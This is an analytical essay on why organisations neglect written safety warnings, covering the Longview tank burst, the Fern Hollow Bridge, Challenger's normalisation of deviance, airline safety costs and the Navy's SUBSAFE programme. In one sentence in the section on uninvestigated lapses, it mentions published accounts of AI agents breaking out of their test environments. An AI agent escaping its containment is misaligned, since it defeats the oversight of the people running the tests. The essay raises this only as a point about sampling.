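Managers at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, had a written warning about the risk, whereas in Baltimore nobody had asked about it. On 26 May 2026 a tank at the mill burst, killing 11 workers and releasing about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot caustic liquid that breaks wood down into pulp. Ten months earlier, a contractor had measured the tank's walls and found the lower part thinner than the minimum safe thickness. According to CSB's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), the contractor reported that the tank was "not fit for continued service" without repairs and recommended an internal inspection. The same contractor found large areas still too thin in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The company did not repair the tank, inspect it from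 inside, take it out of use or limit how much it held.

The last of those options would have been the quickest. The wall of a tank has to be thick enough to resist the pressure of the liquid above it. To a good approximation, the thickness needed at any height is

t = whd / 2S,

where w is the weight of a cubic foot of liquid, h is the depth of liquid above that point, d is the tank's diameter and S is the stress that the steel can safely bear. Thickness is proportional to depth, so a thinner wall can safely hold a shallower tank. When the tank burst it was about 90% full. A limit of 60% would have cut the pressure at the bottom by a third.

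That limit would have left less room in the tank, which the mill kept partly to hold white liquor when another unit stopped unexpectedly. On the morning of the accident, a fault had shut down the digester, the vessel that uses the liquor, while more liquor kept flowing into the tank. Under the limit, the mill might have had to stop production sooner.

If a proper repair had cost $5 million, delaying it for a year at 8% interest would have saved $400,000. Eleven deaths, valued at $13 million each, come to $143 million, so waiting made sense only if the chance of a burst was below about 0.3% a year. The contractor gave no percentage, but rated the likelihood and consequence of failure as high. The tank stood in a courtyard between buildings with workshops, break rooms and locker rooms on the ground floor. Maintenance crews met there shortly after seven each morning, and the tank burst at about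 7:09. Holding those meetings elsewhere until after the repair would have cost almost nothing and would probably have saved most of the victims.

A former engineer told the CSB that the mill's previous owner, Weyerhaeuser, chose the courtyard in 1987 because it was the space available, and built no barrier to contain a spill. That choice determined how many people a burst could kill. But OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026) points out that managers at Nippon Dynawave decided when and how to fix the tank. Owners had repaired it in 1999, 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2017, so the gaps between repairs grew from three years to six, and almost nine years then passed without another. This looks like the drift that Rasmussen described, but the dates alone can't establish it without the size of each repair and how fast the steel was thinning.

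The state's regulator has reached a firmer conclusion than the CSB. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026) describes emails in which company staff discussed the options, and attributes the burst to liquid pressing on walls that had become too thin. The department cited 75 violations, but 43 of them are for the same lapse, counted once for each week the tank stayed in use. The $9.2 million fine is the largest the department has ever issued and equals about 6% of the $143 million. The company also lost its tank and may face prosecution.

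The company plans to appeal, saying that the state left out important context and that nobody has yet established the root cause, according to KLOG's *Nippon Appealing State Penalties for May 26th Disaster*. The CSB is still examining how the tank failed. If the burst started somewhere other than the thin walls, repairing them might not have prevented it, but the managers still ran the tank for ten months after reading that it was unsafe.

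### The Fern Hollow Bridge

Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge fell about 100 feet into a park on 28 January 2022 with a bus and several cars on it, but nobody died. Its builders had used weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust if it regularly dries out. Blocked drains kept the legs wet and salty, so they corroded until they had holes in them.

NTSB's *Improving the Identification, Prioritization, and Completion of Follow-up Actions on Bridges* (2023) lists 14 inspections of a bridge between 2005 and 2021, and the inspection reports documented corrosion in its legs from the start. Workers cleared the drains in 2009 while replacing the downspouts, but some had clogged again by 2011. Inspectors kept asking for maintenance until the last inspection, four months before the bridge collapsed. In the 11 years before the collapse, the city did not do the maintenance they asked for.

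If keeping the drains clear cost $20,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, it was worth doing as long as it lowered the yearly chance of losing a $25 million bridge by at least 0.08 percentage points. Clear drains would also have made the bridge last longer, so the city probably lost money by not maintaining them.

Several public bodies shared responsibility for the bridge, but only the city could order the work. NTSB investigators cited the city's failure to act on repeated recommendations in their statement of probable cause. The Pittsburgh Union Progress (2024) reported that the board's chair held the city, as owner, mainly responsible. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) also faults Pennsylvania's transport department for not making sure the city did the repairs, and for inaccurate calculations of how much weight the bridge could bear. City officials therefore knew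 that the bridge was rusting but had poor information about how close it was to falling. The federal highway agency could demand accurate calculations but could not order maintenance such as drain cleaning.

### The substation that closed Heathrow

A fire at the North Hyde electricity substation in west London on the night of 20 March 2025 closed Heathrow Airport for most of the next day. In its final report, Britain's National Energy System Operator (2025) traced the fire to a bushing, an insulated sleeve that carries a high-voltage conductor into a transformer. Moisture had most likely got in and caused a short circuit. An oil sample from July 2018 had shown high moisture in the bushing. According to the guidance of the substation's owner, National Grid, such a reading indicated an imminent fault and engineers should replace the bushing. They did not, and in 2022 National Grid also deferred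 routine maintenance on the transformer.

If replacing the bushing cost £200,000 and a fire would cost all those affected £50 million in total, waiting a year was reasonable only if the risk was below 0.03%, or about one in 3,000. Both costs are guesses, but a fault that the owner's own guidance classed as imminent must have been more likely than that.

Heathrow had two other connections to the grid, but it had chosen to keep an internal network that needed hours of work to switch over to them. Changing that network would have cost far more than a bushing, and it is much harder to say whether the airport should have paid for it. The energy companies did not generally know which of their customers were critical infrastructure, so National Grid may not have realised how much a fire at North Hyde would cost.

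### The lapses that nobody investigates

The United States has more than 600,000 road bridges, so there would be some shocking cases of neglect even if nearly every owner took proper care. Because investigators visit the places where something went wrong, their findings alone cannot show how common neglect is.

| | Collapsed within ten years | Still standing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner ignored recommended repairs | 8 | 992 |
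| Owner did the repairs | 2 | 8,998 |

Investigators who study all ten collapses find ignored repairs in eight of them, or 80%, but only 10% of all owners ignore repairs. Anyone judging from the collapses alone could therefore wrongly conclude that most owners do. Ignoring repairs is dangerous here, since it raises the chance of collapse from 0.02% to 0.8%, but more than 99% of the owners who do it have no collapse.

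If 8,000 owners ignored repairs and 2,000 did them, with the same eight and two collapses, investigators would write the same ten reports. But the chance of collapse would be 0.1% in both groups, so the repairs would make no difference. Investigators cannot tell from collapsed bridges alone whether a lapse is rare and dangerous or common and harmless. They also need to count the bridges still standing in each group. Published accounts of AI agents that broke out of their test environments similarly leave out the number of equally careless tests in which nothing happened.

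Accident reports are even less useful for the direction test, because nobody investigates a beam that an owner replaced ten years early or a collapse that a timely repair prevented. The reports would therefore seem to show too little protection even in a country that spent far too much on it.

Investigators also find lapses after a disaster that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The Washington regulator interviewed more than 70 witnesses and read more than 40,000 documents about the Longview mill. An investigation that thorough would probably find some violations at most workplaces. OPB reports two smaller fines against the mill in the months after the burst, one for $2,890 over a complaint about a broken valve. The fines may mean that the mill was unusually careless, or only that inspectors had started looking.

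### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn how the war ended, while each of the other four groups read that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred.

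| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate from people told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace treaty | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace treaty | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff found that people who were told an outcome judged it 15 to 23 percentage points more likely, whichever outcome it was. He then asked new participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave higher estimates for the outcome they had read about, so they could not set the knowledge aside.

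Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias in a legal setting in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. Participants considered whether a city should pay for someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case debris collected against it and caused a flood. Among those who decided beforehand, 24% thought the precaution was justified, while 57% of those who acted as jurors after a flood found the city negligent for not taking it. Reminding jurors about hindsight made no real difference. Both groups had the same evidence about costs and risks, and the jurors were supposed to apply a rule like Judge Hand's. Knowing about the flood therefore seems to have changed the judgment of roughly a third of the participants.

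It can be reasonable to revise a risk estimate after an accident. Suppose an engineer thinks a tank is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 5% yearly chance of bursting. If it bursts within the year, the engineer should be 98% confident that the higher figure was right. But it is a mistake to blame managers as if they had known this before the burst, when the best available estimate was about 2.5%. In this example, 2.5% is already well above the break-even risk at Longview, so the managers would be at fault whichever estimate is used. With a less dangerous tank, whether they were at fault could depend on the estimate.

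The last weeks of Champlain Towers South show how easily hindsight can make small problems look like warnings. About three weeks before the collapse, a gate beside the pool deck jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch. NIST investigators, who had a structural model of the building and knew where to look, recognised this as a sign that the deck had broken around a column, but a resident would have seen only a stuck gate. Witnesses also described the gate after the collapse, when they had good reason to remember it as important. A crack in a nearby planter is better evidence, because NIST had a photograph of it from early June and one from 14 months earlier in which the planter looked sound. The photographs show that the deck was moving, but not that anyone at the pool should have known it was about to fall.

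### Warnings written beforehand

A document written before an accident is not affected by hindsight. The Longview contractor, the bridge inspectors in Pittsburgh and the engineers who sampled the oil at North Hyde did not know what would follow, but their reports named the part, described the fault and recommended a remedy. The knowledge test is therefore reliable in those three cases. It is less reliable for the owners of Champlain Towers South, who had a written warning about corrosion but none about the missing strength, and for the Key Bridge, where the general method was available but nobody had applied it.

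Hindsight can still affect which document an investigator picks out. A large company receives many warnings, and some are vague, exaggerated or wrong. Managers may have grown used to warnings, as they had before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to the guidance, the moisture reading at North Hyde meant a fault was imminent, yet the transformer ran for more than six and a half years afterwards. If many bushings with the same reading never fail, engineers may have had some reason to doubt the guidance.

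A warning can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 tanks and call 50 unfit. Over the next year, two of those 50 burst, and so does one of the other 950. The alarm was false for 48 of the 50 tanks, so most owners who ignored it will think they were right to. But a tank called unfit had a 4% chance of bursting, about 38 times the risk of the others and more than ten times the break-even figure at Longview. All 50 owners should therefore have acted, including the 48 whose tanks did not burst.

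Some investigators have looked beyond the asset that failed, which provides some of the missing evidence about assets that did not fail. At Longview, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries cited the mill over the tank that burst and 13 others that had not, for skipping regular internal inspections or for not dealing with problems that external inspections had found. In Pennsylvania, NTSB investigators and federal engineers examined ten steel-frame bridges similar to Fern Hollow and found blocked drainage, debris and corrosion in milder form. Inspection reports had already described these problems. After the Key Bridge collapse, the NTSB identified 68 older bridges in 19 states that ocean-going ships pass and whose owners had no current assessment of the risk from a collision.

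In all three comparisons, the lapse was more common than the disaster. These comparisons are better evidence of a pattern than any number of collapses, because they include tanks and bridges that had not failed. But the tanks and bridges were not a random sample. The 14 tanks had the same managers, the ten bridges resembled one that had fallen, and the NTSB selected the 68 bridges because they lacked an assessment. The NTSB said it did not know how widespread poor maintenance was among the more than 10,000 American bridges made of uncoated weathering steel.

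A fairer study would choose bridges at random, record which owners had ignored repairs, and follow all the bridges for years. Much of the information already exists, since American owners regularly report the condition of their bridges to a national inventory, but the inventory does not record whether anyone made the repairs that inspectors requested.

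## Studies of how organisations handle warnings

Accident investigators start from a failure and usually work to a deadline. A researcher who spends years studying an organisation's internal documents can follow a warning through every meeting where people discussed it, including the many after which nothing went wrong. The best-known study of this kind concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape.

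### What the files added

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent almost ten years studying the Challenger disaster, which the presidential commission had three months to investigate. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified to the commission.

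Vaughan expected to find misconduct, because the commission had reported that managers broke NASA's rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared three of the most controversial decisions with the rules and found that the managers had complied. For example, in July 1985 NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of O-ring damage, and a manager then waived it before every remaining flight that year. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review.

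Other phrases meant less inside NASA than outside it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to read that O-ring erosion was an "acceptable risk". Vaughan found the same phrase in the documents for other shuttle parts, because engineers had to judge every remaining risk acceptable before a launch. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo of "catastrophe". That was NASA's official term for the effect of losing any of more than 700 parts, so in Vaughan's view Boisjoly's readers did not take it as a special alarm. This helps explain the managers' calm, but it also points to a fault in the system, since engineers had no stronger official word for a part that was getting worse.

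### How damage became acceptable

The designers of the space shuttle's boosters had not expected any O-ring erosion. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that engineers found it on 14 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last, five of them among the first 14 flights and nine among the next ten. Early on, engineers would trace the damage to a local cause and fix it, and the next few boosters would come back undamaged. Later the damage became so frequent that it seemed routine. Yet the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that since December 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

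Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. At NASA it took five steps, which engineers and managers repeated flight after flight:

1. Engineers find damage that the design does not allow and treat it as a possible danger.
2. They officially record the danger.
3. They analyse the damage and calculate how much more the joint could tolerate.
4. They officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, and the accepted damage becomes the standard for judging the next case.

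The fifth step is the harmful one because it replaces a fixed limit with one that rises each time a shuttle survives worse damage. Suppose reviewers accept damage up to 20% deeper than the worst a shuttle has already survived. No single decision looks reckless, but after ten such decisions they will accept damage about six times as deep as the original.

NASA held a four-level review before each launch to catch such errors. Engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the same material had been cut to two pages and was covered in ten minutes. Senior managers and safety staff could challenge what the booster team showed them, but they relied on that team for the analysis. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide a problem even when no one intends to.

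Money and schedules also affected what people noticed. One booster manager told Vaughan about spending far more time on parachutes than on joints, because losing a booster that sank was expensive, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about −1 °C. Thiokol's engineers had too few tests below 12 °C to know whether the O-rings would seal, and they recommended against launching. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the recommendation by telephone, without video.

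The engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin at the launch site. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument, and attacked that argument unusually harshly. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. Their senior managers overruled the engineers and returned with a recommendation to launch. People at the other two sites had expected a cancellation, unknown to the engineers, and did not realise that the engineers still objected. Some participants with relevant information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or because they deferred to those in charge.

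NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe. According to Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006), managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe on the night before the Challenger launch. When evidence is thin, this change can decide whether a launch goes ahead. Suppose a delay would cost $2 million and the loss of the shuttle and crew would cost $2 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if the cold adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Engineers who believe that it adds 5 points, fifty times that threshold, have good reason to delay, but they cannot prove the launch unsafe because it will probably succeed.

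After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, charted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier launches and found a clear link. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues that this chart would have stopped the launch. The engineers had the data before the launch, but nobody thought to analyse it this way.

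Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. It could still be neglect, which requires no bad intent. A delay would easily have passed the cost test on the figures above, and the temperature comparison needed only existing records. But the comparison was less obvious than it looks in hindsight, since even the engineers most worried about the cold did not think of it.

### Calculation or habit

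The rival explanation is the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows that an action is dangerous or illegal and does it anyway because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. NASA had a motive, because it had promised frequent, cheap flights and was short of money. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, the commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. This implies calculation only if they knew, and "should have known" is compatible with Vaughan's account.

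| Evidence | Expected from amoral calculators | Expected if danger had come to seem normal | What Vaughan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Managers break or evade them | Managers follow them | Managers followed them |
| Engineers' earlier advice | Engineers object and managers overrule them | Engineers and managers agree | The engineers who opposed the launch had earlier prepared the analyses that accepted the damage |
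| Other faults | Managers keep flying if a delay costs more than the risk | Managers stop for faults that still look dangerous | NASA halted flights for faults such as a cracked fuel duct |

The engineers' earlier advice is the best evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Someone shrewdly weighing safety against revenue would also follow the rules, to avoid blame, and would stop for a fault likely to destroy an expensive shuttle, so that behaviour fits both accounts. But the engineers had little reason to join a scheme to trade safety for revenue, and they had repeatedly agreed before the evening of the teleconference that the boosters were safe to fly. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe, though this evidence is weaker because it comes from what they said after the accident.

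The commission's choice of witnesses had obscured this agreement. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

Research on other organisations suggests that deliberate calculation is uncommon, though the evidence is thin. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. People can also knowingly break the law and still consider it normal in their industry, as did executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment. The threat of punishment will not deter people who believe they are acting properly, so Vaughan recommends changing budgets, targets and reporting lines as well as punishing offenders.

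Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, objected to her account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The philosopher Robert Allinson also objects, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, that she makes the disaster look like the inevitable product of routine. The teleconference partly supports these objections, because Thiokol's engineers broke with routine by recommending a delay, and their managers could have upheld that recommendation. Normalisation explains why the launch seemed reasonable to many of those present, but it does not show that they had no choice.

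The pattern recurred at NASA. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Engineers had seen foam damage since the first shuttle flight in 1981 and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When some of them asked for satellite pictures of *Columbia* in orbit, managers turned them down for not using the proper channels and again wanted proof of danger. NASA had reorganised its safety staff after *Challenger*, but the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the programmes they oversaw.

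*Columbia* is only partly an independent test of the theory, since it involved the same agency and Vaughan helped to write the official report. Worried engineers had written a series of memos about the O-rings, but there was no similar series about foam, so an investigator who looked only for ignored written warnings would have missed this second case of normalisation.

### Risk estimates from Apollo to the shuttle

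In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, Jones (2019), a NASA engineer, argues that the usual focus on the launch decision is a mistake, because the shuttle's most dangerous features were already built into its design by the time engineers were debating O-rings. He traces the problem to the Apollo moon programme of the 1960s, whose planners had calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the moon. NASA's head feared that publishing such figures could do irreparable harm, and the agency cancelled its numerical risk analysis.

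Apollo then landed on the moon six times without losing anyone in space, although a fire during a ground test had killed three astronauts. Many at NASA concluded that risk analysis was too pessimistic and that good engineering was enough. But the frightening estimate had driven engineers to reduce risk wherever they could, so Apollo's success did not show that the estimate had been foolish. The shuttle's designers inherited NASA's confidence but had no such estimate to push them to reduce risk. They put the crew beside the fuel tank instead of above it, protected the craft with fragile tiles, and left out the escape and launch-abort systems that Apollo had carried. These choices saved weight and money and helped NASA sell the programme to Congress.

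When NASA did put numbers on risk, it sometimes chose figures that suited it. A contractor found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but the NASA office that commissioned the study decided to assume one failure in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. By 1986 the agency's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

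*Challenger*'s 24 safe predecessors could hardly settle that disagreement. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%,

and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The whole programme was a better test. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which would happen only about once in a million such programmes if the managers had been right.

Altering a contractor's figure without evidence is closer to deliberate distortion than anything Vaughan found among the booster engineers. Normalisation may therefore be a better description of the people who reviewed each flight than of those who sold and planned the programme. Jones calls the abandonment of risk analysis the ultimate cause of both disasters, but this is harder to establish, because a NASA short of money might have built the same shuttle even with honest numbers. He also does not say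 what an escape system would have cost, so the cost test cannot be applied to that choice. Cancelling the analysis is easier to fault, since it deprived later designers of a cheap way to assess the risks. NASA brought risk analysis back after *Challenger*.

### What 33 studies have in common

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to many other industries. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, and found 147. They discarded papers that were off topic, unobtainable, too vague, unconcerned with safety or solely about the shuttle, which left 33. Fourteen of these concern healthcare, four oil and gas, three rail, two aviation and one nuclear power. Most of the rest cover other process industries or industry in general.

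The same themes recur across the studies, especially pressure for output, indifferent leadership and a lack of bad consequences. Some hospital staff disconnect a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has fully worn off, to free the operating room sooner. Some train drivers pass so many caution signals on a normal journey that they no longer respond with much caution. Pressure for output appears in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Loss of the sense of danger appears in only three of those 14, but in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

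These papers show that the idea fits many workplaces, but they can't show how common the problem is. Thirteen of the 33 are conceptual articles, including the only one on nuclear power, and most of the others analyse accidents, incidents or legal claims. Sedlar and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of the research. None of the 33, as they describe them, compared organisations that drifted with similar ones that did not, and searching for a problem by name is unlikely to find places without it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which extends the idea to AI companies, cites the review as consistent evidence from every sector, but papers chosen this way can't support a claim that strong.

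Some of the broken rules may also have been bad rules. Some workers in these studies said they could not meet their targets if they obeyed every procedure, and one of the oil and gas papers notes that shortcuts seldom cause serious accidents. The review does not apply the cost test to these shortcuts, so it doesn't show which were neglect and which were reasonable economies.

### Getting people to report near misses

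NASA's records show that the number of anomalies staff reported on shuttle flights fell as missions went by before each of the two disasters. The researchers who compiled the figures thought it more likely that staff had stopped regarding familiar faults as anomalies, though the count could also have fallen because engineers were fixing faults. Dillon notes that people paid attention again only after the occasional large failure.

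*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, 2013) used a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions to find out what else could renew attention to near misses. The database covered flights from 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Staff reported more near misses when NASA's leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when a project's stakes were higher. Each factor raised reporting on its own, but its effect also depended on the other factor.

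The records alone do not rule out other explanations. Leaders may stress safety just after a failure, when staff would be more alert anyway, and people may report trivial faults more often when they know their leaders are interested. Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues therefore ran laboratory experiments, in which messages about safety and about a project's importance each made participants more likely to tell a near miss from a success. Earlier experiments had found that both students and NASA staff tended to mistake luck for safety, but this tendency can evidently be changed.

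Leaders can change it fairly cheaply, but Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, warns that talk is not enough, because employees are good at working out what their managers really value. Reporting a near miss does not guarantee that anyone will fix the cause. NASA's booster engineers recorded and analysed the O-ring damage for years, but the agency kept flying the shuttle and repeatedly put off a permanent repair.

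## Sectors where safety and upkeep are well supplied or oversupplied

Airlines and NASA both collect reports of faults and near misses, but airlines also have a regulator that can order them to fix the cause. Flying has become steadily safer for more than half a century. If neglect is systematic, few sectors should be this well protected, and even fewer should spend too much on protection.

### Airliners

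Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Fatal accidents fell from one for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025, according to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026). Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, but two crashes caused 77% of the 2025 deaths, so a single year is a poor guide to the trend.

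Several institutions support this record. Accident investigators work independently of other authorities and do not assign blame. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system, and the FAA generally does not penalise unintentional violations reported within ten days. Upkeep is also compulsory, and the FAA issued 2,140 binding safety orders, called airworthiness directives, between 2000 and 2009.

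Rules and tests could not have achieved this record alone. According to Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, the accident rate implies that an airliner's critical systems run for more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need over 1,100 years to log that many hours. Manufacturers instead studied failures in service, fixed what they found and kept designs stable, often giving up new materials that promised a commercial advantage. Regulators could not fully enforce this restraint, because nobody can define exactly when a modified aircraft becomes a new one. Downer worries that Boeing no longer works this way. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because bolts were missing. That is a far more ordinary lapse than the obscure faults that cause most mechanical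 failures of airliners.

Care also varies within the industry. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights, about 50 times the North Asian rate of 0.18. Governments completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, and African governments completed 19%. IATA also reports that rigid obstacles near runways probably made some survivable accidents fatal in 2025, although global standards call for structures near runways to break on impact.

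### What airline safety costs

A low accident rate could mean that airlines and regulators spend the right amount on safety or too much. *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) compared the cost of new federal safety rules with the number of deaths in each kind of transport.

| Transport | Deaths per billion passenger miles | Cost of new rules per death that occurred |
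|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 0.038 | $31 million |
| Buses | 0.26 | $69 million |
| Commuter aircraft and air taxis | 4–11 | $11 million |
| Private cars | 9.09 | $0.15 million |
| Private aircraft | 30–160 | $0.5 million |

These figures show how many deaths the rules had to prevent to be worthwhile. They do not give the cost of preventing a death, since nobody knows how many people would have died without the rules. American transport officials then valued a life at $9.1 million, so the airline rules, which cost $6.4 billion, had to prevent about 700 deaths, more than three times the number of people who died in airline accidents over the period. The car rules cost $63 billion and had to prevent about 6,900 deaths, equal to about 2% of road deaths over the same period.

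Three crashes of large jets could kill 700 people, so the airline rules may still have been worth their cost. Waycaster and colleagues examined two airline accident investigations and two car recalls, and found the investigations more cost-effective than the recalls. But additional spending would probably have saved more lives on the roads. Waycaster and colleagues suggest that the public demands more safety when someone else is responsible for the passengers. They also cite earlier research that market forces alone give airlines too little reason to improve safety, so the airlines' losses from a crash cannot fully explain why they are so careful.

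### Thresher, Scorpion and SUBSAFE

The U.S. Navy designs, inspects and operates its own submarines, and its sailors die if one sinks, yet it sent USS *Thresher* to sea with pipes it had reason to distrust. The submarine sank during a test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A brazed pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

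During *Thresher*'s last overhaul, shipyard workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% were substandard. If the untested joints had the same defect rate, about 400 of them were substandard too. The Navy had also tested ballast systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The joint results meet the knowledge test, and checking the remaining joints would have cost little compared with losing a nuclear submarine and its crew.

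Within two months of losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. Workers must keep signed records of the materials, welds and tests for these parts. The Navy will not certify work without these records, however good it is. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the job and restore the system to its certified condition. One office manages each submarine's cost and schedule, a second sets the technical requirements and a third audits the work. The official who certifies a submarine must resolve any dissent and confirm that all three offices agree.

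The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the next 50 years, according to Rear Admiral Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee. This comparison overstates the improvement a little, because the 16 include many early and wartime boats (Lloyd, 2006, *SUBSAFE*, a NASA briefing). Only three sank after the Second World War, or one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about eight submarines in 50 years, and the chance of losing at most one was about 0.2%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but nuclear submarines were also replacing diesel ones, so SUBSAFE may not be the only cause.

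The one submarine the Navy did lose, USS *Scorpion*, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Accounts differ on whether SUBSAFE covered it, but Navy papers quoted in *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999) show that it was in the programme and had not received full certification. In July 1966 the head of the Navy approved it for a trial of shorter, cheaper overhauls. His successor explained in a September 1967 letter that, because of urgent operations, the Navy sometimes postponed part of the safety work and limited a submarine's depth instead. An April 1968 memo gave 1974 as the date for *Scorpion*'s full certification.

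*Scorpion*'s last overhaul cost $3.2 million, including $2.3 million for its reactor, when a standard overhaul cost over $20 million. It sailed without a working emergency system for blowing its ballast tanks. A court of inquiry found that the missing SUBSAFE work had nothing to do with the loss, and Sullivan told Congress that the programme would not have prevented it. Bradley suspects that flooding began a chain of failures in a badly maintained boat. The official cause remains unknown, so confidence in either view is hard to justify. Still, the Navy was postponing safety work to save time within a few years of losing *Thresher*. The claim that no certified submarine has sunk does not cover boats whose certification the Navy put off.

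SUBSAFE itself has needed correction. In 1969, after a request to delay the overhaul of USS *Queenfish* by a year, inspections gave "surprisingly poor" results, and the Navy added regular checks of critical parts between overhauls. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency and a tendency to treat standards as goals. Rasmussen described this kind of drift, but here auditors noticed it before another submarine sank.

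### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick studied how organisations with dangerous work avoid accidents day to day. Aircraft carriers were surprisingly good at this, given that their young, constantly changing crews land jets about a minute apart on a moving deck. The researchers saw that even a junior sailor could stop a landing, that several people watched for the same mistake, and that in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. In air traffic control, colleagues gathered behind a busy controller to help look for conflicts. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, some people with relevant information kept quiet out of deference.

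Critics object that researchers apply the label "high-reliability organisation" after the fact. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and applying the label if the answer was in the tens of thousands. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because after n dangerous operations without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the true disaster rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 safe operations, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or an average of one disaster a year for an organisation that performs 10,000 operations a year.

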